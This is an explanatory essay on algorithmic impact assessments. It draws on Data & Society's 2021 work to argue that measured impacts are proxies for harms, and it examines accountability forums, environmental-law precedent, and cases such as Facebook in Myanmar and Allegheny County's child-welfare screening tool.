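# Impacts as proxies for harms in algorithmic impact assessment

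## What is an algorithmic impact assessment, and how does an impact differ from a harm?

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a process that documents an algorithmic system, evaluates its likely effects and assigns responsibility for them. Such systems are software that helps decide, for example, who gets a loan or parole, or where police patrol. Under most proposals, a public agency or company would carry out the assessment before using the system. *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report by Moss, Watkins and colleagues for the Data & Society Research Institute, argues that the "impacts" in these assessments differ from the harms people suffer. On its account, an impact is a proxy that assessors measure in place of a harm. Whether an AIA protects anyone then depends on how good the proxy is and who chooses it.

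### The environmental model

The idea comes from American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which Moss and colleagues misname the National Environmental Protection Act, requires federal agencies to write "a detailed statement" on any major action they propose that would significantly affect the human environment. As the law stood in July 2025, this environmental impact statement has to cover reasonably foreseeable effects, unavoidable damage, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing. The agency has to invite public comment when it announces that it will prepare a statement. If it expects no significant effect, or does not know whether there will be one, it normally writes a shorter environmental assessment, limited to 75 pages instead of the usual 150. A bill that would tighten the timetable for these reviews (Jones 2026, *Senate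 Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*) passed the Senate in November 2026 but was not yet law when Geman (2026) reported the vote in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*.

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* includes a case from 2014. Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of federal land in northeastern Wyoming, and for that it needed a permit from the Bureau of Land Management. It hired a firm of environmental consultants, who sent fieldworkers to record the state of the air, soil and water and to look for endangered species and historic remains. From several decades of research on gas development the consultants then predicted what the wells would change, graded each change by its severity, and recommended ways to limit it. They compared Anadarko's plan with a smaller version of the project and with no construction at all. The Bureau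 published the document, took comments from anyone who wished to send them, and issued the permit. (The authors call the document an impact statement. The Bureau's own title for it was "Environmental Assessment", the shorter kind.)

### From police software to public agencies

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst applied this model to algorithms in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2018), published in an issue of the *Georgia Law Review* dated 2017. The article dealt with predictive policing, in which police departments mine data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. Selbst objected mainly that departments bought the software without knowing how well it worked or whether it discriminated, and that nobody had much reason to find out. The two rigorous evaluations Selbst could cite, from Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, had found no benefit over traditional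 policing.

Selbst therefore proposed that police departments write "algorithmic impact statements" before they adopt such tools. A department would have to examine all the reasonable alternatives, including buying nothing. For each one, it would explain the design choices and measure how well the tool works and how unequally its results fall on different racial groups. It would not have to explain why the software behaves as it does, since there may be no answer. The public could comment, and the threat of a lawsuit would discourage skimpy statements. Selbst acknowledged that such a rule is mainly procedural and would not stop a department determined to discriminate. He wanted the statements to produce knowledge that would otherwise not exist, so that legislators could later judge whether they needed something stronger.

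A few months later, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) extended the proposal from the police to all public agencies. The paper came from the AI Now Institute, a research group that had already called on core public agencies to stop using unaudited "black box" systems. Under its scheme, an agency would assess its own systems for effects on fairness, justice and bias, give outside researchers a way to review them, tell the public about a system before acquiring it, and answer the public's comments. People affected by a system could also challenge an inadequate assessment. By 2021, Canada required its federal agencies to complete a questionnaire of this sort, and legislators in the United States and Europe were considering schemes of their own.

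### Two works by the same five authors

Moss, Watkins, Ranjit Singh, Madeleine Clare Elish and Jacob Metcalf then set out their theory in a conference paper, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021). They wrote it for the computer scientists and social scientists who attend FAccT, the main annual conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Their report is longer and more practical, and is intended for readers including regulators, advocates and technology companies. In the paper, they observe that the early proposals focused chiefly on how a system works and left largely implicit who has to answer to whom, and for what.

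Their method was comparison. They read the laws, agency guidelines, sample assessments and scholarly criticism that have grown up around five older kinds of impact assessment:

- Fiscal assessments estimate what a new development will cost a city and what it will bring in.
- Environmental assessments follow the NEPA pattern.
- Human rights assessments examine how a company's operations affect the rights in the Universal Declaration; companies usually commission them from consultants.
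- Data protection assessments are a duty of organisations under the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, when their handling of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk.
- Privacy assessments are a duty of US federal agencies whose systems hold information about identifiable people.

From these five, the authors drew ten elements that, they say, every kind of impact assessment shares. They chose the five because their themes resemble those of algorithmic harm and because the institutions that use them would also take part in AIAs. They left out health, social and racial equity assessments, among others. Neither work is an experiment or compares places that have AIAs with places that do not. In a third, shorter paper from the same year, *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) acknowledged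 a lack of empirical evidence on how, or whether, AIAs would become effective. The documents can support an argument about how assessments work and where they tend to go wrong.

### Impacts stand in for harms

Data & Society's report describes a harm as an adverse consequence as people experience it, and an impact as a measure that someone has defined so that institutions can act together to reduce harms. For example, if software that screens job applicants makes mistakes about women more often than about men, the unequal error rates are the impact, and unfair exclusion from the job is the harm.

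Harms depend on circumstances, as Metcalf and colleagues stress, while impacts are standardised so that cases can be compared. One wrongly rejected applicant may have savings and a second offer, while another may lose the right to stay in the country, but both add the same amount to the error rate. This loss of detail also makes the measure useful, because a regulator cannot compare two products by reading thousands of individual accounts.

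An environmental assessor estimates how much of a pollutant a project will put into a river. That measurement is a proxy for the harms people downstream experience, such as illness, crops they cannot eat, and a stretch of water they no longer enjoy. Connecting the two takes several kinds of expertise. A chemist knows how the toxin travels through groundwater, a clinician knows what it does to the body, and a developmental psychologist knows how children learn after exposure. The pollutant level is a good proxy when this combined knowledge reliably links it to the harms. For this reason, the authors want assessors to identify the harms before they decide what to measure.

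Most kinds of assessment also define an impact as a difference between two worlds, one with the project and one without it. If *Y* is the quantity that interests the assessor, then

impact = *Y* (with the system) − *Y* (without the system).

Suppose the hiring software wrongly rejects 20 of every 100 qualified women and 10 of every 100 qualified men, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the recruiters it replaced would have wrongly rejected 16 of the women and 12 of the men, a gap of 4 points, the software has widened the gap by 6 points. If the recruiters' gap had been 12 points, the same software with the same errors would have narrowed it by 2 points.

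An auditor with good records, and some way of telling who was qualified, could calculate the gap between two groups of applicants under one hiring process. Nobody can observe the difference between that process and another for the same applicants, since they went through only one. Assessors have to estimate it from past hiring or from similar firms, and the estimate depends on their assumptions about what would otherwise have happened. Metcalf and colleagues therefore call the assessment of impacts "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor". They and their co-authors use "impact" a little loosely, because the hiring example in the report measures a gap between groups under one process, while their general account defines an impact as a difference between what happens with a system and what would have happened without it. Both figures are proxies for the same harm, but they can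 support opposite conclusions, so assessors have to specify which one they mean.

### Who answers to whom

The other half of the argument concerns accountability, which the paper defines using a 2007 article by the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens. Bovens describes accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum" in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the Wyoming case, the paper treats Anadarko as the actor and the Bureau of Land Management as the forum, which could have refused the permit or demanded changes.

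NEPA divides the roles of actor and forum less clearly. The law requires the federal agency to do the assessment, and even when the company's consultants draft the document, the agency must evaluate it independently and take responsibility for its contents. The Bureau was thus both a forum for Anadarko and an actor that others could challenge in court. This double role fits Bovens's definition well enough, but a diagram with one actor and one forum leaves out the judges who can find an assessment inadequate, and their power to do so is part of what has given environmental review its force.

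Other kinds of assessment have weaker forums. City officials who approve a development after a fiscal assessment answer to voters at the next election. A company that commissions a study of its own effects on human rights usually decides for itself which findings to act on, with public anger as the only outside pressure. The paper concludes that voluntary audits and promises of transparency, however useful, do not amount to accountability, because the people who judge the system belong to the organisation that runs it.

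### Co-construction

The main theoretical claim, called co-construction, is that people decide what counts as an impact and who must answer for it as part of the same process, and each decision shapes the other.

1. Any sizeable system has more effects than anyone could list or measure, so an assessment has to select.
2. To select an effect as an impact, people must be able to trace it to some decision and to a party who could have decided otherwise. They need an actor.
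3. The actor and the forum must then describe the effect in terms that both can use. They agree on categories and measures, often after a long dispute.
4. Once those categories exist, they fix what the actor has to explain. Effects outside them fall to nobody.
5. A new forum, or a new responsible party, can therefore bring new impacts into view, and a new measure can make someone responsible who was not responsible before.

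Environmental law is the best example. In the decades after 1970, lawsuits, further statutes and scholarship broadened the meaning of "environmental impact" until a single impact statement might cover chemical pollution, archaeological remains, traffic, and whether earlier projects had already burdened the same communities. These things are grouped together because agencies have to answer for all of them, not for any scientific reason.

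Impacts are both constructed and real, according to the paper, which says "constructed" is "not in opposition to real". The pollutant is in the river whether or not anybody assesses it, but people decide to test for it at a particular point, against a particular baseline, and to make a particular company answer for the result. The paper's practical advice would make no sense unless some of these decisions were better than others.

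A stronger form of the thesis is harder to accept: according to Data & Society's report, there are no impacts to measure without relationships of accountability. Yet researchers have measured the effects of algorithms without any such relationship. Metcalf and colleagues themselves discuss Gender Shades, a project led by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, which showed that commercial facial recognition systems made the most errors on the faces of darker-skinned women. The researchers had no formal power over the companies, but a follow-up study found significantly less bias in the systems they had audited than in others they had not. One can reply that these findings were measurements and would become "impacts" only before a forum, but then the strong claim is true by definition. The history of environmental assessment supports the weaker claim, that who must answer influences what gets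 measured, and this is enough for Metcalf and colleagues' purposes.

People choose which impacts serve as proxies for harms, and they can choose badly, so the report sets three requirements for any AIA. It must keep impacts as close as possible to actual harms. It must involve a broad and diverse group in designing the assessment, because no regulator, company or affected community knows enough by itself to judge whether the measures are adequate. And it must deal with the failure modes of each of the ten elements, meaning the ways people can arrange an element so that the assessment no longer protects anyone, as when officials hold a public consultation only because the rules require one. The report deliberately offers no model AIA, on the grounds that the right arrangement will probably differ from one field to another and that the people a system affects should help make it.

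## Why do measured impacts miss the harms that people experience?

An honest assessor with good data can still produce figures that reveal little about the people a system hurts. The two 2021 works contain four explanations. Assessors put different kinds of harm on one scale. They look for effects that their tools already measure. Once a measure becomes a target, assessors and the companies they assess aim at the measure itself. Assessors also count errors, although a system can do damage without making any. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and much of it comes from two cases, Facebook in Myanmar and a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania.

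### Unlike harms on one scale

In 2016 the city council of Menlo Park, California, had to decide whether to allow a large development near the centre of town. Residents had reason to care about school quality, street safety and the kinds of jobs available. According to Data & Society's report, consultants converted all of these into one measure, the effect on the city's budget. This let the council weigh them against each other, but the council could not tell from a budget figure which children would be in crowded classrooms.

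Algorithmic harms may be even harder to quantify. Metcalf and colleagues point out that these harms are often dispersed, so they show up only in aggregate, while the technology industry tends to favour strictly numerical measures. They add that the people who suffer most usually have the least power over an assessment, so their harms are the most likely to be left out. Their evidence for this last point comes from studies of environmental racism, not of algorithms.

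### Assessors find what their tools measure

Computer scientists have developed many ways to measure whether a system treats groups differently. In the United States, according to Metcalf and colleagues, this work has concentrated on the groups protected by Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Companies want to limit their liability and agencies want to show that they comply, so both have reason to measure these disparities first. But these measurements miss discrimination on other grounds, such as poverty, and harms that fall on everyone alike, such as an interface designed to trick its users.

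A small experiment shows how much a form can influence the people who fill it in. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, divided 38 students on an AI ethics course into teams and gave each student the role of machine-learning scientist, product manager or user representative. Each team had one 80-minute online class to complete an impact assessment template from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, Canada's Treasury Board or Microsoft. Half the teams assessed an imaginary lifelike video chatbot as a general-purpose product, and half assessed it as a tool for first-round job interviews.

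The templates broadened the students' thinking. Half the students changed which of seven values they considered most urgent for the product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. Afterward, several listed effects on people who would never use the product, such as lost jobs, which nobody had listed before.

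The new worries also reflected the wording of the forms. The five students who named stereotyping as a top concern after the exercise had all used Microsoft's template, which prompted them to consider it. Only the American form included a question about children, and several students who used it began to worry about them. One student who used the Canadian form complained that none of its questions had made the team think about which groups might suffer disproportionately.

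Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, and every team used a form, so the 80 minutes of discussion might account for some of the change. But discussion alone would not easily explain why particular worries appeared among users of particular forms.

One possible remedy is to ask more people. In *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022) used ratings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. For each of several hundred algorithmic tools used in American government, five workers rated whether the tool could have negative effects on society and explained their answers. The researchers discarded explanations that gave no real reason, which left 2,560 explanations covering 745 tools. They sorted these into 21 topics, first with software and then by hand.

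About 67% of the explanations mentioned some part of society that the tool might affect, such as healthcare or the environment, and 40% raised a concern about the algorithm itself, such as bias or privacy. Financial costs came up in 22%, usually alongside a poor rating. Each additional worker brought up new topics, but by the fifth worker there were fewer new ones.

These workers named a much wider range of effects than a disparity metric measures. But they were guessing from a description, and the study did not test whether those effects had happened. In 61% of cases, they disagreed that the tool could do harm. They may have been right, since many of the tools were things like pollution monitors, but people who do not live with a system are also badly placed to notice what is wrong with it.

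### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people make it a target. Metcalf and colleagues apply it to impact assessments, arguing that organisations that work only on the measured impact will fail to reduce the harm it stands for. They give no worked example.

Suppose that 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men apply through the hiring software from the earlier example. The software wrongly rejects 200 of the women and 100 of the men, a disparity of 10 percentage points. The vendor then retunes it until it wrongly rejects 150 of each. The disparity is now zero, and an assessor who measures only disparity will record the problem as solved. But the software still rejects 300 qualified people, as many as before, with 50 fewer women and 50 more men among them.

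If *w* women and *m* men are wrongly rejected, the disparity is (*w* − *m*)/1,000 and the number of people excluded is *w* + *m*. The first depends on a difference and the second on a sum, so a vendor can bring the disparity to zero with almost any number of people excluded:

| Setting of the tool | Women wrongly rejected | Men wrongly rejected | Disparity | Qualified people excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
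| Original | 200 | 100 | 10 points | 300 |
| Retuned to the middle | 150 | 150 | 0 | 300 |
| Improved for women | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Worsened for men | 200 | 200 | 0 | 400 |

A vendor whose only target is zero has no reason to prefer the third row to the fourth, and the fourth may be cheaper.

The disparity is still worth measuring. Under the original setting, a qualified woman was twice as likely as a qualified man to be wrongly turned away. Unequal treatment is a harm in itself, even to someone who finds another job the next day, and retuning the tool ended it. An assessor should therefore report both the disparity and the total, and find out what happened to the people rejected.

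Targets do not have to be numbers. One of Johnson and Heidari's students noticed that many of the harm-reduction questions on the Canadian form were about whether a procedure existed. The form accepted any in-house procedure and did not specify what it should contain, so an agency could satisfy such a question with a document that nobody reads.

### Harm from systems that work

An algorithmic system can hurt people when it works exactly as specified, as well as when it fails to. Data & Society's report calls this the specification dilemma.

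Facial recognition is the report's main example. When the software makes a false match, police may arrest the wrong person, who then loses time to interrogation and jail and may never regain a good reputation. Other errors have locked tenants out of their apartment buildings and drivers out of the accounts they use to earn a living. Error rates are a reasonable proxy for harms like these, although a false match causes harm only when someone acts on it.

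Even a correct match by the software can discourage people from attending a protest or joining a political group, or help a stalker identify a stranger in the street. Police and others have often used it on minority communities that had long been under surveillance. A lower error rate does not reduce these harms and may increase them, because more accurate software is better at tracking people. An assessor who looked only at accuracy would still record it as an improvement.

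This does not settle whether anyone should use the software, since an accurate match might also find a kidnapped child. Someone has to decide whether the purpose justifies the harm, and knowing the error rate doesn't help them decide. Data & Society finds the same confusion in how companies reply to outside audits. The companies too often explain why a system works as intended and ignore the harm that accurate results may do.

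### Facebook in Myanmar

By 2018, about 650,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, had fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh, and Facebook was accused of playing a key part in the conflict. The company commissioned a human rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit consultancy.

For BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), the consultants read company documents and interviewed Facebook employees. During two visits to Myanmar, they also consulted around 60 people, including human rights defenders, civil society groups, government representatives, technology start-ups and foreign investors. They joined discussions managed by Facebook on one visit and worked independently on the other. BSR then ranked the possible effects by factors including how many people each could reach, how serious it would be for the victims, and whether it could be remedied.

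It arrived at seven priorities: security, privacy, freedom of expression, children's rights, non-discrimination, access to culture, and standard of living. Security covers threats to life from people who use Facebook to incite violence, while standard of living covers the chance to develop online shopping through Facebook Marketplace. One of the security impacts, quoted by Metcalf and colleagues, is that Facebook may not identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or coordinate harm. This describes a lapse in moderation but not what happened to people as a result.

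The four-page executive summary of BSR's assessment of Facebook in Myanmar does not contain the word "Rohingya". In the chapter on Myanmar, BSR reports a United Nations fact-finding mission's conclusion that serious crimes under international law had taken place, and refers readers to other publications for the details. BSR's *Our human rights impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, a commentary on the assessment, was more direct, noting that the use of Facebook to spread anti-Rohingya sentiment featured prominently in the mission's report.

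Both 2021 works describe the assessment as leaving out the refugees, but they differ on how it treated genocide. Metcalf and colleagues count two mentions of the word "genocide", one about Facebook's removal of military officials from the platform and one about remedies Facebook could offer victims. According to Data & Society's report, the assessment did not directly acknowledge the genocide. Both descriptions can be true if BSR used the word only when discussing what Facebook had done or might do. But someone who read only that report could easily conclude that the assessment never used the word.

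In its defence, BSR stated at the outset that it was not conducting a fact-finding mission, and its purpose was to change how the company behaved. In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted on Facebook's behalf that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite violence. BSR also recommended that Facebook explore ways to preserve the content it removed, and that it supply evidence to any international body set up to investigate. Facebook (2018) later updated its announcement of the assessment to report that it had begun giving data preserved in 2018 to such a body.

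Metcalf and colleagues also partly credit the assessment for the removal of military accounts, including the commander-in-chief's. BSR's text refers to the removal of senior military officials as already done, so the finished document cannot have prompted it, though the work in progress might have.

The case is good evidence that an assessor can follow an accepted method, list the relevant rights, and still say very little about the victims. It is weaker evidence that this made Facebook's response worse, because nobody can know how the company would have responded to a blunter assessment.

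### Predicting child abuse in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the proxies were in the algorithm itself rather than in the assessment, as BSR's were. Any assessor who accepted the algorithm's output without question would therefore rely on them too.

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline about a child, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. In 2015 the county invited bids for a tool to help with this decision, and a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein won. Their Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculated a risk score from linked public records, including those of the police, schools and mental health services, sometimes for several generations of a family. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the tool predicted whether someone would report the child again if the screener took no action, and whether the authorities would take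 the child from the family into foster care if the screener sent an investigator.

The first event is another report and the second is a decision by officials, so neither is itself an injury to a child. Virginia Eubanks made this objection in the 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. The tool may miss children whose suffering nobody reported, because the records don't show it. And if callers and officials have been quicker to suspect some families than others, the tool's risk scores will reflect that suspicion. Poor families are especially exposed, since those who rely on public services have the fullest records.

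In the sentence that Metcalf and colleagues quote, Eubanks locates the greatest source of racial bias in "the very way the model defines maltreatment". (Data & Society's report prints "measurement" as the last word, which is probably a slip.)

Three reviews of the tool came to very different views of it:

- **Fairness.** Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues looked for demographic bias in the scores and for ways to recalibrate them, with the aim of making predictions equally accurate across groups. But a tool can predict foster placements equally well for Black and white children and still reproduce an unfair pattern of placements, because the placements are the standard against which its accuracy is judged.
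- **Ethics.** Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill asked whether the tool was likely to do better than the alternatives, including carrying on without one. They assumed that families would experience the agency's involvement mainly as support.
- **Families' experience.** Eubanks found people who saw it otherwise. Some struggling parents avoided asking for help, because another contact with the agency might raise their score. No accuracy figure would reveal this harm, since a family that stays away creates no record.

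Anyone who read the three accounts in succession, Data & Society's report remarks, might suppose that they described different systems.

The tool's design addresses part of the criticism. The score was a recommendation to a human screener, who made the decision. Investigators did not see the score, so it could not influence what they found. The designers had also invited the fairness and ethics reviews. Dare and Gambrill's comparison matters too, because a screener without the tool starts from the same reports, with whatever bias they contain. Data & Society calls the process that produced the tool exemplary, and adds that Eubanks also thought it was probably a best case for machine learning in social services. But hiding the score from investigators does not remove the bias in the older records that the tool learned from.

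### If every measure is a proxy

The designers could also make a more basic defence, that any such tool has to predict something officials record because no county has a record of every child who has been hurt. Other measurements rely on proxies too. A thermometer, for example, shows how far a liquid has expanded, and people read that as temperature. If every measure is a proxy, then calling impacts proxies is not a criticism of them.

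Metcalf and colleagues accept that assessors cannot do without proxies, but they argue that proxies "must constantly be scrutinized" to make sure they are adequate. Companies and regulators should have to justify to each other how they built their measures. They should not adopt a metric from an existing audit without asking whether it suits the purpose, and they should check the results of one discipline against those of another.

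Environmental regulators once permitted levels of lead exposure that later research linked to effects on children's thinking and behaviour. The permitted level had served as a proxy for safety, and researchers could show it was a bad one because they had evidence about the children themselves.

The Allegheny score is much harder to check than a thermometer, which anyone can test against another thermometer or a pan of boiling water. Comparing the score with the county's later decisions shows only whether the tool predicted those decisions. Finding out whether it identified children in danger requires evidence from other sources, such as hospital records of injuries or interviews like Eubanks's, and each of these has gaps.

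Constant scrutiny also has a drawback that is missing from the reply. If the measure changes every year, a regulator cannot tell whether a product has improved, and a company cannot know in advance what it has to achieve. A workable scheme would have to keep its measures fixed for a time but still let outsiders have them reconsidered when there is evidence of a harm they miss. Eubanks had such evidence in Allegheny County, but no outside body had both the job of weighing it against the other reviews and the power to order a change.

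## How do the authors propose to keep impacts close to harms?

Anyone who tries to check whether an assessment has captured the real harms soon runs into a circle. Metcalf and colleagues call it the assessor's regress and present it as a chain of questions and answers:

1. How can we detect the harms an algorithm causes? By carrying out an AIA.
2. How can we tell whether the AIA was adequate? By seeing whether it detected the possible harms.
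3. How can we find out what the possible harms are? By carrying out an AIA.

They adapted the idea from the sociologist Harry Collins, who studied scientific controversies. Scientists accept a result because a sound instrument produced it, but they may judge the instrument sound because it produces accepted results.

According to Metcalf and colleagues, the regress ends only when a legitimate forum accepts that the assessment has covered enough. They argue that nobody can make this judgement alone. Regulators lack technical expertise and contacts in the affected communities. A company would be judging itself and would rely on data its product already records. Journalists and academics cannot see how a system was designed or order anyone to change it. The people who live with a system often know its harms best, but they have no access to the design either. Metcalf and colleagues want these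 people paid for their help. Together, these groups could agree on which harms to measure and how much weight to give each.

Agreement can end a dispute without making the assessment right. Regulators once permitted levels of lead exposure that harmed children, an example Metcalf and colleagues use to warn against presuming that an assessment is complete. New evidence corrected the mistake. Seeking agreement from more people might not have, because parents probably could not have noticed a small effect on children's thinking that shows up only when researchers compare many children.

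People also discover harms in many ways that don't involve an AIA, which makes the problem less circular than it looks. Eubanks, for example, learned by talking to families in Allegheny County that they were avoiding help. However, no amount of evidence can show that every harm has been found, and Metcalf and colleagues accept that this certainty "remains forever elusive". Someone therefore has to decide when to stop looking, and a forum can do so if it can reopen the question later.

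### The ten components

Data & Society divides the design of an assessment into ten components and lists 29 failure modes across them. The table gives one example for each component.

| Component | Question it answers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of legitimacy | What law or accepted norm gives the assessment authority? | The law is so vague that companies regulate themselves. |
| Actors and forum | Who answers to whom? | One organisation plays both roles. |
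| Catalyzing event | What triggers an assessment? | Broad exemptions let developers avoid it. |
| Time frame | When does it happen, and how often? | A single early assessment misses effects that appear after launch. |
| Public access | Who can read it? | The document is public but too technical for most people. |
| Public consultation | Whose views do assessors seek? | The people most at risk cannot afford to take part, or never hear about it. |
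| Method | How do assessors predict and measure effects? | Developers fill in a checklist without studying the world outside. |
| Assessors | Who does the work? | Consultants soften their findings to stay in favour with the industry. |
| Impacts | What do assessors measure? | The measure gives no clue about how to reduce the harm. |
| Harms and redress | What happens to people who are hurt? | People whose harm the assessors missed have no way to report it. |

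A fault in one component can undo good work in another. US agencies may complete a privacy assessment at any point before they launch a system, so even an excellent assessment can come too late to change the design. Exemptions can also undo good work. Canada's defence department decided that a hiring tool needed no AIA because the tool did not make the final decision on candidates.

Public access can also make up for weaknesses elsewhere. In April 2020, Germany's public health authority announced plans for a Covid contact-tracing app. Critics published their own data protection assessment, and scientists wrote an open letter. According to Data & Society, the authority changed how the app would handle data after this outcry.

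### How a forum fails

Actor/forum collapse occurs when the organisation that runs a system also judges it. Data & Society describes a US federal agency that decided in 2013 to use facial recognition to compare photographs of visa and passport applicants with counter-terrorism databases. Its own chief information coordinator assessed the plan and reported that it complied with every existing norm, and the agency posted the report on its website. The possible impacts included fines, lost public trust and cancellation of the project, all of which the agency would bear. An organisation that assesses itself can easily measure its own risks instead of the applicants'. An internal ombudsman might help, but Data & Society argues that robust accountability requires a forum outside the organisation.

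Some forums are outside the organisation but cannot compel a change. Readers of a published privacy assessment, for example, can complain but cannot stop the project. A forum can get its power from the law or from social and political norms that companies dare not ignore.

Even an independent and powerful forum can fail because of legal endogeneity, Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh's term for the process by which regulated organisations come to define what compliance means. Lawmakers need some ambiguity in the law, and managers want discretion over how they run their business. Companies resolve the ambiguity with their own procedures, which regulators come to accept as what the law requires.

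Suppose a law required employers to assess "adequately" whether their hiring software was fair. Vendors would probably report the gap in error rates that their software already calculates. An overworked regulator who saw this figure in every report might begin to ask for it, and any company that supplied it would then have complied. The industry would have chosen which impact was assessed, without anyone lying or hiding anything. In 2021 Metcalf and colleagues said this may happen to AIAs, but they gave no case in which it had.

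### Why environmental assessments can lead to court

Human rights assessments derive their legitimacy from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but international law does not require companies to carry them out, nor did any jurisdiction when Data & Society published its report in 2021. A company usually commissions one after harm has occurred, as Nike did following allegations of child labour in its supply chain. It then decides whether to publish the results. By contrast, an environmental assessment is compulsory and public, comes before the project, and leads to a decision by a government agency.

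People can challenge that decision in court. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) explain in *A relationship and not a thing* that opponents of a project sue the agency that accepted the assessment rather than the company that wants to build. US law lets people challenge an agency's action if it adversely affects them, while a suit against the company would require proof of a more direct, material harm. Opponents can argue that the assessment ignored effects that matter to them, that its methods understated a danger, or that the agency should have chosen a less harmful alternative.

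A human rights assessment produces no such decision. A Rohingya refugee could not have asked a judge to send Facebook's assessment back for being incomplete. Refugees could try to sue over the harm itself in local courts, but anything Facebook did in response to the assessment was voluntary.

Environmental lawsuits have also widened what assessors look for. Campaigners objected that agencies kept approving polluting projects near disadvantaged communities that already had more than their share. Public concern and lawsuits led to an executive order requiring agencies to consider environmental justice. A later president can revoke such an order, but it shows how people outside the government can get a harm counted as an impact.

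### The limits of the environmental model

NEPA requires agencies to study environmental damage but not to choose the least damaging option. It imposes "no substantive environmental obligations", according to a 2025 briefing by the law firm Jones Day, *US Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide Substantial Deference to Agencies*. Under a similar law for algorithms, an agency could find that a tool wrongly rejects thousands of people, publish the finding, answer the public's comments and buy the tool anyway. Data & Society acknowledges a version of this problem, quoting the environmental lawyer Luke Cole, who argued that placing unwanted facilities in neighbourhoods where people of colour live was a success of environmental law, not a failure.

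The Supreme Court has since weakened the model further. Environmental groups and a Colorado county challenged the federal Surface Transportation Board's approval of an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, and a lower court agreed that the Board had studied the effects too narrowly. On May 29, 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA* (Buffa, O’Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Court held the Board did not have to consider the effects of oil drilling upstream of the railway or refining downstream. ELR's case summary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), describes these as separate projects in other places and at other times.

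The decision also requires judges to give agencies "substantial deference". According to Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*, they should not micromanage an agency's choices about scope, alternatives and amount of detail within a "broad zone of reasonableness". Opponents who challenge an assessment attack almost exactly these choices. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that when a court finds a violation and orders more analysis, it need not always cancel the approval in the meantime. People can still sue, but they are less likely to win and may gain less if they win.

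The ruling closely fits the theory of co-construction. The Court reaffirmed that an agency need not analyse effects it has no authority to prevent, so pollution from an oil well counts as an impact only for someone who has to answer for it. But the ruling also weakens the example the authors rely on most. Lawmakers could still subject AIAs to stricter court review, or ban the use of tools whose measured harms exceed some limit, but they would have to write these rules into the law because copying NEPA would not achieve either.

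### Why audits are not enough

Researchers, journalists and companies already audit algorithms. Data & Society sorts these audits by the auditor's relation to the developer:

- In a **third-party** audit, outsiders study a system with no help from the developer, usually from its outputs. The news organisation ProPublica used historical records from Broward County, Florida, to examine COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.
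- In a **second-party** audit, the developer hires an outside auditor, who can look inside the system. The client sets the terms and may keep the results confidential.
- In a **first-party** audit, the developer's own staff test the product. They have the best access, but they test it against the company's own goals.

All of these can supply evidence. Data & Society expects the records of first-party audits to make up a large part of any AIA. Engineers have devised "datasheets" that record where data came from and "model cards" that describe how a model performs and what it is meant for. Without such records, even the company that released a system may know little about it.

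But an audit does not oblige anyone to act on it. In their 2022 paper, Metcalf and colleagues describe an investigation by German journalists of software that scored job candidates' personalities from video interviews. Adding a bookcase to the background or changing the picture's tint significantly changed the scores. This is strong evidence of a bad product, but a rejected candidate might never learn that software was involved. A developer can also dismiss an outsider's findings by citing design details the outsider could not see.

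Companies sometimes respond, as the makers of facial recognition software did after Gender Shades. Metcalf and colleagues reply that such changes depend on goodwill or fear of bad publicity. This is a good reason to want a forum, but the improvement is still useful to the people whose faces the software used to misread.

### Making harms count in court

In their 2022 paper, Metcalf and colleagues also argue that a regulator that deals only with developers will come to depend on them for its measures. They now call legal endogeneity inevitable in such two-party schemes, a stronger claim than they made in 2021, though they still offer no algorithmic case that demonstrates it. Their remedy is to add the public as a third party that can hold the regulator to account, mainly through the courts. In their view, accountability is a relationship between people and institutions, so it can't be built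 into an algorithm.

American courts make this difficult. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete and particular injury that has happened or is about to happen. The defendant must have caused it, and the court must be able to remedy it. Algorithmic harms often start with data about whole groups, but standing requires an injured individual. Robert Williams could sue the Detroit police in 2021 because they had wrongly arrested him. But according to Metcalf and colleagues, people have no legal way to get the biased data behind a facial recognition system thrown out altogether.

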